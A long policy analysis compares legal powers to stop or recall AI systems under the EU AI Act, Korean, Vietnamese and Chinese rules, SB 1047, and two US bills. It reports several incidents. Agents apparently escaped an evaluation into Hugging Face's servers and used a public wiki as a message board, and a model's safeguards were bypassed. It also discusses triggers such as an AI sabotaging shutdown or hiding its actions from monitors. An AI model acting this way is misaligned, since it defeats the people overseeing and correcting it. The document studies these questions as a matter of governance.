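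If anyone does object, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult both sides and decide whether the measure is justified. It has six months from the original notification to decide, or 60 days for a banned practice. In the ambulance example, it would have until 12 October. If the Commission upholds the recall, every country must restrict the software; otherwise, the first country must lift its recall.

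This limits the damage from a mistaken recall, since only one country loses the software while the others examine the case. But a correct recall may take months to reach patients elsewhere. The other regulators could evaluate the software themselves in the meantime, although they would be repeating the first regulator's work.

Under Article 82, a regulator can act against a high-risk system even if it complies with the Act. If the regulator finds that the system still presents a risk, perhaps because it fails on a kind of call that nobody thought to test, it must require the company to remove the risk. The Commission reviews the decision.

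Article 82 does not repeat the step in which the regulator takes over after a refusal. The Market Surveillance Regulation probably fills this gap, because it requires regulators to ensure that a product is withdrawn or recalled if the risk persists.

### Alerts, tests and requests for general-purpose models

National regulators have no power over general-purpose models as such. The Commission supervises their developers through its AI Office.

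A panel of outside scientists can start the process. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts, who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (*Article 90*). An alert requires a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). That means 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled, so not voting has the same effect as voting against the alert.

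The Commission may act without an alert, so the threshold of thirty-one experts can't block a stop, even though that is a lot of people to persuade in an emergency. The Commission may also take no action after receiving an alert.

The Commission can ask a developer for its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The panel has no such power, so under *Article 91* it must send the Commission a "duly substantiated request", and the Commission decides whether to pass it on. The panel might therefore need the Commission's help to get the evidence for an alert that it sends to the Commission.

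*Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can do this when a developer's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access through the interface that customers' programs use, or by other means, including source code. This power is the Act's best remedy for developers running most of the tests themselves, but it still depends on the developer granting access, and the penalty for refusing is a fine.

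Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask a developer to comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A recall has no such condition and needs only to be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission could ask for one on the first day of an emergency, although a court would probably expect strong evidence.

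Before making such a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

Although the article uses the word "request", a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101. The same maximum applies to refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers.

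### A refusal in 2027

Suppose a model's agents begin breaking into company networks in January 2027, and the developer will not restrict the model. The dates in this example are invented because this part of the Act sets no fixed deadlines.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January | The panel votes by 34 of 60 to send an alert. | Article 90 |
| 20 January | The Commission informs the board of national representatives and asks the developer for its incident logs within two weeks. | Articles 90 and 91 |
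| 3 February | The developer supplies some of the logs and calls the break-ins isolated. | Article 91 |
| 8 February | After consulting the board, the AI Office requests access to the model. | Article 92 |
| 15 March | Testers reproduce the fault, and the AI Office opens a structured dialogue. | Articles 92 and 93 |
| 31 March | The developer offers only better monitoring. The Commission asks it to restrict the model in the EU within a week. | Article 93 |
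| 7 April | The deadline passes and the model is still running. | Article 93 |
| 8 April | The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings, the first step towards a fine. | Article 101 |

More than ten weeks pass between the alert and the request to restrict the model. The Commission could skip most of the steps in between, but it would still depend on the developer to comply. Article 79 requires a national regulator to act when a company refuses. The provisions on general-purpose models contain no equivalent, so the Commission's next step is to fine the developer.

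Three percent of annual worldwide turnover is about 11 days of revenue. If a developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, the maximum fine would equal about 55 days of its European revenue. A developer that expected a longer suspension might find it cheaper to refuse and pay. But this comparison leaves out the cost of running the service, the customers who might leave and possible further fines for continuing to refuse.

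### When the developer also makes the product

Many popular chatbots come from the same company that built the underlying model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, put most of these products under the AI Office alone. It did the same for AI built into very large online platforms, such as Grok on X, which the Commission was already investigating under another law.

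The AI Office has a national regulator's powers over these products, as well as additional powers. It can require a company to make a product inoperable. If the company refuses, the AI Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it does not comply, and can also impose fines.

For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the daily penalty would be at most about €2.7 million. At that rate, the penalties would take 219 days to reach €600 million, the maximum single fine (3% of turnover), and would keep accumulating after that. If the company earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, its European revenue would be about €11 million a day. Without a fine as well, the daily penalty might therefore not make refusal unprofitable.

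This arrangement slows national regulators somewhat. A regulator that suspects such a chatbot breaks the Act must ask the AI Office to step in, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The national regulator keeps its authority over other companies that use the chatbot, so it could still act against a hospital's use of it.

The Omnibus also lets a company settle a case by making binding commitments. The AI Office can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

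### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left most of the enforcement powers in place.

| Provisions | What they cover | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Banned practices | In force, with bans on AI-made sexual images of people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material added on 2 December |
| Articles 14, 20 and 26 | The stop function, the developer's corrections and the deployer's suspension | Not yet: 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency calls, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
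| Articles 75 to 75d | The AI Office's powers over products | In force |
| Articles 79, 81 and 82 | National measures and their spread | In force, but with few high-risk duties to enforce |
| Articles 90 to 93 and 101 | Alerts, requests, evaluations, recalls and fines for general-purpose models | In force |

A national regulator can therefore use Article 79 today against a banned "nudifier" app, or against a risky system that breaks the Act's transparency rules. It cannot order the ambulance software off the market for failing the high-risk requirements, because those requirements do not apply yet. The ambulance service also has no duty under the Act to suspend its use of the software, though it may choose to.

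The EU blamed the delay on late technical standards and on countries that were slow to set up their regulators. Some powers in the table may therefore have nobody ready to use them.

After December 2027, many systems already on the market will still be exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older high-risk system for years without the Act requiring a stop button.

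### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the AI Office sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 developers in late August. Some of the requests concerned safety and security, and others concerned copyright and transparency. Most went to companies that were not already talking to the AI Office informally. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

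On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when. The date matters because developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay". Cornelißen cites a report in The Next Web that OpenAI's leaders had known about the agents for weeks.

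When a journalist asked about these incidents on 11 September, Regnier replied that developers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Regnier threatened a recall but did not order one. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely, but thinks this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned one in connection with particular incidents. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 in June suggested that a threat can work without an order, but the Commission had no earlier case like the stopping of Fable to make its threat credible.

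### Can a regulator press the stop button?

According to Perez, stop-button requirements such as Article 14's are rarely detailed enough to settle who may stop a system and when, or what to do if the system resists.

Other articles require deployers to suspend use, developers to correct or disable their systems, and regulators to step in after a refusal. But as of December 2026, the duties on deployers and developers will not apply for at least another year.

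Article 14 gives the stop button to the person who oversees the system, not to the regulator. However, a recall under Article 3(16) can mean disabling a system that deployers already have. A regulator can therefore order the system stopped, and can direct the order to the deployers if the developer refuses.

The regulator has no way to carry out its own order. This matters most if every party refuses to comply or if the harm happens within minutes. The EU could require developers to give regulators a working switch, but an attacker who stole access to it could shut down every ambulance service that used the software. For a system like that, it is probably safer to leave the switch with the dispatcher and give the regulator the power to order its use.

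The definition of recall in Article 3(16) also covers only AI systems. Article 93 lets the Commission ask for the recall of a model, but the Act does not define what that involves. If the model runs on the developer's servers, a recall could sensibly mean cutting off users in the EU. A recall could not reach copies that people have already downloaded.

Perez also finds that none of the 40 laws and standards he surveyed fully specifies what evidence must be preserved through a stop or when a system may run again. The AI Office can order a company to keep its data and documents, which partly fills the gap on evidence. Article 79 implies that a high-risk system may return once it complies, but does not specify how the developer should prove compliance. Article 93 sets no restart conditions for a recalled general-purpose model, so the developer would have to negotiate them with the Commission,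 much as Anthropic did with the Commerce Department.

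## Korea, Vietnam and China: stopping powers spread across agencies

In the EU, a national regulator can restrict a dangerous AI system only after the company has failed to act. Vietnam's AI law has no such condition. Under Chinese rules, officials must wait for the company to refuse, except in serious cases. A Korean law lets any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown.

Perez found binding stopping provisions in only seven of the forty laws, standards and company policies he examined, and five of the seven come from these three countries. By his classification, only Korea and Vietnam give a public authority power over an AI system in operation, rather than over its sale or the service built on it. His survey covers what the provisions authorise, not whether any agency has used them.

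### Korea: a request that is almost an order

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for emergency shutdowns since June 2020. Under Article 60(3), the head of a central administrative agency may request a shutdown "if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

The agency can ask anyone who develops or uses the technology, or who provides services with it. If ambulance software in Seoul began to rank stroke calls as minor, the agency could ask the developer to stop it for every customer. It could also ask the ambulance services directly, and their staff could start ranking calls themselves within minutes. The paragraph does not mention hosts. A cloud company might count as providing services with the technology, but it could argue that it only rents out servers.

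An agency can act before an accident happens and without finding that anyone broke the law. But the harm must be physical, so the agency probably could not act against an AI agent that was emptying bank accounts.

Article 60 does not define good cause or name anyone to judge it. An ambulance service with nobody to rank calls by hand would have a strong claim, because stopping the software might kill more people than leaving it on. The case is harder when a developer disputes the danger, as Anthropic did in June 2026. If honest disagreement counts as good cause, a confident developer can always refuse. Requiring the developer to stop first and argue later seems a better fit for a power reserved for imminent harm. Under either reading, the developer decides first, because the system keeps running until somebody acts.

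Article 60 contains no penalty for refusing. Any fine would have to come from another provision, such as the act's article on administrative fines. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2020) administers the act.

The article also does not require anyone to build a shutdown function. The Minister of Science and ICT may publish minimum protection measures, including emergency shutdown and the algorithm it needs, but can only recommend that companies adopt them. An agency could therefore ask a company to activate a function that does not exist. Korea's newer AI act funds research into how to implement emergency shutdown, so legislators probably considered the problem unsolved.

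### Twenty agencies and no lead

Perez doubts that Korea's shutdown power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the central government with no institution dedicated to it. The act does not define "central administrative agency", although another article extends the term to agencies under the president and the prime minister.

Formally this is a one-of-n rule, since any one agency can act alone. In the earlier five-party example, such a rule caught almost every danger, but that assumed every party had examined the system. Suppose instead that twenty agencies hold the power, that each is examining a given system only 2% of the time, and that an agency that looks recognises a danger with probability 0.7. These figures are invented. If the agencies act independently, the chance that at least one of them calls for a stop is:

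1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.7)^20 ≈ 25%

A single agency with a duty to watch the system would reach 70%. The twenty agencies would match that only if each watched the system about a twelfth of the time.

The agencies would all investigate a spectacular accident at once. But each might expect a better-placed agency to request the suspension, and none would want to be blamed for shutting down ambulance software by mistake.

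Spreading the power across agencies has advantages. A health ministry knows more about hospitals than a technology ministry does, and one reluctant minister cannot block a stop. Korea could keep these advantages by leaving the power with the agencies that now hold it and giving one agency a duty to watch for dangers and alert the others.

Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since 22 January 2026, puts one official in charge, the Minister of Science and ICT. If the minister suspects a violation, they may demand data or send investigators. If they find one, they may order the company to stop or correct it under Article 40(3), and a company that ignores the order faces an administrative fine.

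Companies' duties under the act include managing risks throughout a system's life and responding to accidents. For "high-impact" AI, they must also assign people to oversee the system. Perez notes that a company without these measures could have to stop providing high-impact AI until it has them.

Article 40(3) therefore lets the minister end a violation, which may or may not end the danger. A developer with no risk plan might have to stop software that works well, while one with all its plans in order could keep selling software that misranks strokes, unless the minister can show that the errors themselves reveal a breach. In either case, the minister could order a stop only after an investigation.

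### Vietnam: a power that does not wait for refusal

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires developers and providers to promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, according to the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Providers in this law are companies that supply a system under their own name. Deployers must record and report the incident and help with the repair, but the article does not expressly require them to suspend their own use, which the EU's act will require.

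State agencies may themselves require a suspension, recall or reassessment "when necessary". Perez points out that they can do so even if the developer has not failed to act. For example, an agency could order a suspension an hour after an incident, while the developer was still looking for the fault. But Article 12 does not specify how much evidence an agency needs to show that a suspension is necessary.

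The agency has to wait for an incident, but the law's definition includes events that only risk significant harm. A misranked stroke call would probably count even if a dispatcher caught the mistake. A laboratory finding about a model that nobody has yet misused fits the definition less easily, because the event must occur "during the operation" of the system.

Two other articles partly fill this gap. Article 10 lets an authority require a temporary suspension if it finds discrepancies or dishonest declarations during an inspection, much as California could suspend Cruise for misrepresenting safety information.

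Article 35 covers systems that were already running when the law took effect. Their providers and deployers have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. The systems may keep operating in the meantime unless the responsible authority determines that they pose a risk of serious harm, in which case it can request their suspension or termination, even if no incident has occurred. Until this power expires with the transition period, an old diagnostic system is easier to stop in this respect than a new one.

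Vietnam also spreads responsibility for AI across ministries and provincial governments, but the Ministry of Science and Technology is the lead agency. Vietnam dropped a proposal for an independent national AI committee, according to VOV's *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*. The ministry therefore leads both the development of national AI infrastructure and the supervision of dangerous systems, a conflict that an independent committee might have avoided.

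### What Vietnam's regulators will know, and when

Even an agency that can act without waiting for a refusal must first learn of the incident. Decree 142, which fills in the details of the law, gives providers and deployers 72 hours to file a preliminary report on an urgent incident and five working days for other serious incidents. They must also preserve the relevant logs and send a follow-up report within 15 days, according to a summary by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026).

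Agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face could do a lot of damage in 72 hours. Companies are supposed to report through a national online portal, which had not launched by 5 June 2026.

Inspectors may demand logs and training data, but the duty to explain a high-risk system to the authorities does not cover its source code or model parameters. Officials could see what the system did but might need the developer's help to find out why.

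If the developer refuses to stop, Article 29 provides for administrative or criminal sanctions and leaves the details of the administrative sanctions to the government. Enforcing sanctions against a foreign company would be difficult. Tilleke & Gibbins report that only foreign providers of certain high-risk systems need an office or representative in Vietnam, and that the prime minister had not yet issued the official list of high-risk systems.

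Vietnamese officials may also be able to stop an AI system under cybersecurity law. A decree in the official gazette, Công Báo (2026), covers suspending information systems and revoking domain names. Revoking a domain name would cut off a website without the developer's cooperation, but probably only if a Vietnamese registry controls the name.

### China: corrections first, except in serious cases

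China wrote its rules mainly to control information, as Perez observes. Under the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, a company that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem, for example by training the model further.

When a company breaks these rules, Article 21 directs regulators to first apply the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or set a deadline for corrections. They are to order the service suspended "if corrections are refused or the circumstances are serious". Article 21 does not define serious circumstances, so regulators have wide discretion to suspend a service without first setting a deadline.

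The technical requirements for these services include a rule, cited by Perez, for suspending a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day, but they do not require a company to be able to halt a model.

In July 2026, further measures took effect for human-like interactive services, such as companion chatbots. Article 24 requires a company that discovers a major security threat to limit the service's functions or stop the service, and to keep the records. Under Article 30, regulators who order corrections may also make the company suspend new registrations or related services. If the company refuses to make the corrections, or the circumstances are serious, regulators must order it to stop the service.

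This intermediate step lets regulators keep a chatbot from reaching new users while the company fixes it. The fines are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) when people's lives or health suffer. A large company would lose far more from the stop order.

Article 25 also requires app stores and other distribution platforms to refuse, suspend or delist an offending app.

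### What regulators gain and lose by waiting

| | Korea, Article 60(3) | Korea, Article 40(3) | Vietnam, Article 12 | China, Articles 21 (2023) and 30 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order a stop | Head of any central agency | Minister of Science and ICT | Competent state agencies, with a lead ministry | Relevant regulators, including cyberspace officials |
| Trigger | Imminent harm to life or body | Violation found after investigation | Serious incident | Violation of the measures |
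| Is refusal a precondition? | No | No | No | Yes, unless circumstances are serious |
| Who carries it out | Developer, user or service provider | Company that broke the act | Developer or provider | Company running the service |
| Penalty for refusal | None in Article 60 | Administrative fine | Administrative or criminal sanctions | Penalties in other laws; fines up to 200,000 yuan under the 2026 measures |
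| Restart | Not specified | Implied once the violation ends | Agency may require reassessment | Not specified |

A developer's refusal is useful evidence because a regulator doesn't need to understand how the model works to prove that the developer missed a deadline. An agency that acts "when necessary" has to defend a technical judgment. Waiting for the deadline also gives the developer a chance to repair one feature, which hurts customers less than losing the whole service.

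But a company can respond without refusing and still fix nothing. If Malaysian law had required a refusal before a block, X could have cited its replies about user reporting as cooperation, and the regulator would have had to argue that an inadequate answer was a refusal. China's exception for serious circumstances avoids that argument, but the company may then dispute whether the circumstances are serious.

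Vietnam's rule makes a mistaken stop more likely, because an agency can suspend a system before the developer has explained what happened. Article 12 also sets no deadline for the agency to confirm or lift the suspension. A time limit like the 72-hour one described earlier would solve this second problem.

Vietnam comes closest to having a procedure for restarting a suspended system. A repair that significantly changes a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks the system against the law's requirements. An outside assessor is required only if the system is on a list set by the prime minister. Otherwise, the provider may do the assessment itself, so a developer could certify its own repair.

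An agency that doesn't have to wait for a refusal can order a stop sooner, but the system won't necessarily stop sooner, because in Korea and Vietnam the developer or its customers still have to switch it off. China's app stores can act without the developer or its customers, but delisting an app stops only new downloads. Perez also found no law or standard in his survey directed at the online hubs that distribute AI models.

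## The AI Kill Switch Act and California's SB 1047

A Korean agency can ask a developer to use a shutdown function, but nobody has built one. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to build one. The governor vetoed it on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the US Congress, would require a similar function and let a federal official order its use.

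### California left the switch with the developer

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have barred a developer from training a covered model until it could "promptly enact a full shutdown." The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, at a cost above $100 million. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, including exact copies and copies built into other software. The definition applied only to what the developer controlled, so it excluded a downloaded copy on someone else's machine.

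The bill also required the developer, when shutting down a model, to consider "as appropriate" the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. An ambulance service, for example, might lose the software it uses to rank calls. The bill did not explain how to weigh that harm against the danger from the model, so a developer that wanted to keep its model running could have cited the risk to its infrastructure customers.

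Under SB 1047, no official could order a shutdown directly. Each developer had to write a safety protocol describing when it would shut a model down, publish a redacted copy and follow it. The developer therefore set its own conditions for a shutdown, and the state's attorney general could sue if it ignored them. The law firm Pillsbury put the maximum penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. The bill also put duties on companies that run large computing clusters.

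California and New York have since passed narrower laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which require developers to report serious incidents but don't give anyone the power to stop a model. An official who learned from one of these reports that a model had escaped its developer's control would need another law to stop it. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which describes a rival bill in Congress, groups the two laws with an Illinois law as closely related state statutes on frontier safety.

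### Who the federal bill covers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others over the internet, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

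The revenue test could leave out new models. Fable 5 was three days old when the Commerce Department's order arrived. If "such technology" means one particular model, the bill would not have covered Fable, because it had earned nothing the year before. If the phrase means all of a company's large systems, Anthropic would probably have qualified. On either reading, a new developer could release a dangerous model without being covered by the bill until it had earned $500 million in a year, unless DHS changed the definition.

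The bill can cover companies that sell access to an AI system they did not build. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds, so each might qualify if it earned enough from those models. DHS could then order the host as well as the developer to cut off users.

Each covered company would have to keep the ability to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access
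- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or DHS has identified as risky
- shut the system down

If a retailer's refund agent began approving every request, the developer could suspend that retailer's account without interrupting service to other customers. The bill does not explain how shutting down a system differs from stopping inference. A shutdown would presumably also stop the programs that carry out an agent's instructions, if the developer runs them.

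### One official decides

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
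- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The Homeland Security Secretary would act through the director of DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill does not require either of them to agree, so the Homeland Security Secretary could issue the order or decline to issue it even if both disagreed.

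Letting the three officials decide by majority vote might work better. In the invented example above, one party acting alone caught 70% of dangerous systems and stopped 5% of safe ones. If each official were equally accurate and their mistakes were independent, a two-of-three rule would catch 78.4% of dangerous systems and stop 0.7% of safe ones. The real gain would be smaller, because all three serve a president who can dismiss any of them, and they would probably rely on the same intelligence and model tests. A vote would also take longer, although three people can confer quickly.

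The order must be "proportionate" to the incident, so the secretary could require a limited restriction before a full shutdown. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the technical records of what the system did), tell users how the order affects them, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other technical evidence, which is a stronger check than the sworn statement in the Everalbum case.

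The bill is weaker on restarting a suspended system. An order has no expiry date, and the secretary does not have to say what the developer must do to have it lifted. A developer that repaired its model in the third week would have no procedure for asking DHS to reconsider, because the petition deadline would have passed.

### What happens if the developer refuses

Suppose DHS orders a developer to stop a model at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, and the developer thinks the order is a mistake.

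The developer has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to petition the secretary to reconsider. Petitioning does not pause the order, so the model must stay off in the meantime. If the developer petitions at the deadline, the secretary has until Monday 8 March to decide. If the secretary does not decide by then, the petition fails automatically.

This gives DHS little reason to write a careful answer. The official who issued the order also judges the first challenge to it, and can reject that challenge by ignoring it. The rule does at least prevent DHS from stalling the developer indefinitely.

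The developer also has until 30 April to challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill does not pause the order during the challenge, so the developer would have to ask the court to do so.

If the developer keeps the model running, DHS can fine it up to $20 million for each day of the violation. DHS must first give the developer notice and a chance for a hearing, so the developer would not pay on the first day, but one that kept the model running for 30 days could owe $600 million. A company that never built the required shutdown capability faces a lower maximum of $2 million a day.

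DHS can also refer the case to the US Attorney General, who can ask a federal district court for "appropriate relief". That would probably include an injunction, and a company that disobeyed one could be in contempt of court. The Attorney General could sue without waiting for the hearing on a fine, and even before any violation if DHS believed the developer was about to break the law.

One clause could weaken all of these provisions because it excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Congress may want to spare companies that file a report in the wrong format, but a developer whose shutdown function failed during an emergency could also argue that it had a technical defect and a month to repair it. The clause would be safer if it did not apply to emergency orders.

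### Is $20 million a day enough?

In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of more than $65 billion a year. That is about $178 million a day, so the maximum fine would be about 11% of one day's revenue. A developer that just met the $500 million threshold would take in about $1.4 million a day, and the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times that.

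A system that earns $7.3 billion a year brings in $20 million a day, which equals the fine. If a system earns more than this, its developer might make more money by running it despite a suspension and paying the fine than by obeying. The real break-even point is higher, because running the system costs money and some customers would move to the developer's other models if it were shut down.

For most developers, this fine would still be larger than the EU's daily penalty for AI products, which is at most 5% of average daily income or turnover and would reach $20 million only for a company taking in about $146 billion a year. But the EU's maximum rises with the company's income or turnover, while the $20 million would stay fixed unless Congress raised it. Fines alone are unlikely to stop the largest developers, so the injunction matters more for them.

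### Would the bill have applied to the incidents behind it?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill addresses problems caused by the intrusion into Hugging Face and by the abilities of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down. But the bill, read closely, might not have applied to either case.

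It is doubtful that the AI Kill Switch Act would cover Fable, because DHS can issue an order only after a covered incident. Amazon's researchers found the bypass by testing the model, and the government did not point to an actual attack. DHS could argue that the bypass counts as loss of control, because a model that answers forbidden requests is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. That would stretch the definition, because the model is doing what its user asked.

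The same limit applies to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If testers discovered this before anyone misused the model, DHS would probably have no power to stop it. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" in the part on which measures companies should be able to take, but the government can issue an order only after an incident has happened.

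However, an incident does not have to hurt anyone to qualify. A model would meet the definition of loss of control as soon as it hid its actions from a monitor. The refund agent might also meet it, if approving every refund counts as pursuing an unintended goal. The bill can therefore cover fairly ordinary malfunctions, but it leaves out a serious danger that nobody has yet acted on. Adding a trigger for imminent harm would close that gap, but officials would have to act on a prediction, which is easier to get wrong.

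The intrusion into Hugging Face raises a different problem, because the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The exclusion is reasonable because testers should try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and developers would test less if every successful attempt could lead to a shutdown. But OpenAI said the intrusion "occurred during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

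DHS could reply that the test ended when the agents got out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and another company's servers are not a controlled environment. But it does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still running. One of the models involved was also unreleased, whereas the bill covers companies that make their technology available to others. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so its drafters probably did not have this case in mind. They could fix the testing exclusion by ending it as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test.

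### Moving customers to an earlier version

When DHS writes the rules, it must consider measures that include moving operations that depend on an AI system "to a backup system or an earlier version". Replacement is not one of the four abilities that every company must maintain, so DHS could leave it out of the rules. It might then find in an emergency that the developer had no replacement ready.

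To replace a model with an earlier one, the developer has to keep the earlier model's weights and enough servers to run it for everyone who would be moved. Customers have to check that their own programs work with it, because instructions written for a newer model may not work well with an older one. Someone also has to redirect the requests, as Fable's classifiers already did for certain topics.

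The order of the steps depends on the danger. If ambulance software misranks a few calls, the service should switch to its backup before turning the software off. If a model's agents are breaking into company networks, the developer should stop them at once, even if customers lose service for an hour.

A good backup also lets officials be less cautious about ordering a stop. In the earlier invented example, letting any one of five parties stop a system was better than requiring three to agree only if failing to stop a dangerous system did more than about 139 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. If a backup removed nine-tenths of the harm from a needless stop, failing to stop a dangerous system would need to do only about 14 times as much harm as stopping a safe one without a backup.

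This works only if the backup is safe. An earlier version may have the same fault, and if agents have tampered with the developer's servers, an older model on those servers is suspect too. A manual backup avoids both problems but is slower and needs trained staff. Hospitals and ambulance services would therefore benefit from practising working without the AI system, whatever their developer promises.

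### A rival bill with an expiry date

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a U.S. House bill proposed by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through certain means, such as a cyberattack or help with a weapon.

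| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Models used only inside the company | Probably not covered | Covered |
| How long an order lasts | No limit | 45 days at most for a provisional order; 90 days for a final order, renewable |
| Restart conditions | None required | Stated in the order |
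| First review | Secretary decides within 5 days | Hearing and decision within 30 days |
| Maximum fine | $20 million a day | $10 million a day for each violation |
| Criminal penalty | None | Up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

The FRONTIER Act also leaves the decision to one official, the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary must consult an under secretary for AI security, but the bill states that the under secretary does not have to agree.

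The FRONTIER Act handles mistaken orders better in most respects. The secretary must explain an order, disclose the information behind it at a hearing and lift the order once its conditions are met. A final order needs a written finding, and each renewal needs a new one. However, no court could review a provisional order before it became final, except on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model off for up to 45 days, compared with 18 days for the whole Fable outage.

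An order would also cover modified versions of the suspended model, so a developer could not restart it under another name. The developer could usually still run an earlier version in its place, because that version is not a modification of the suspended one.

The bill would also make this procedure the federal government's only way to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, Commerce could not have used export controls against Fable on those grounds.

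### Arguments for and against a federal switch

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act argue that nobody should have to find out during an emergency whether a developer can turn off its model. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says no law currently guarantees that developers can. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that companies with reliable controls will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets, just as brakes let people drive fast. That may be true of companies that sell to hospitals and banks, but if every developer gained from having a switch, there would be less need to require one.

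Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. People can more easily support such a capability in general than agree on which official may use it.

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the objection that stopping a model would disrupt businesses that depend on it. The bill requires DHS to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, and requires orders to be proportionate. It does not require a working substitute before an order takes effect, and waiting for one would be too slow in an emergency.

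A second objection is that the secretary could use the power to punish a company the president dislikes. Some of Anthropic's defenders suspected this in June. The Kill Switch Act offers some protection by requiring a report to Congress on each order, but the secretary does not have to publish the order. The FRONTIER Act requires publication of final orders, with redactions.

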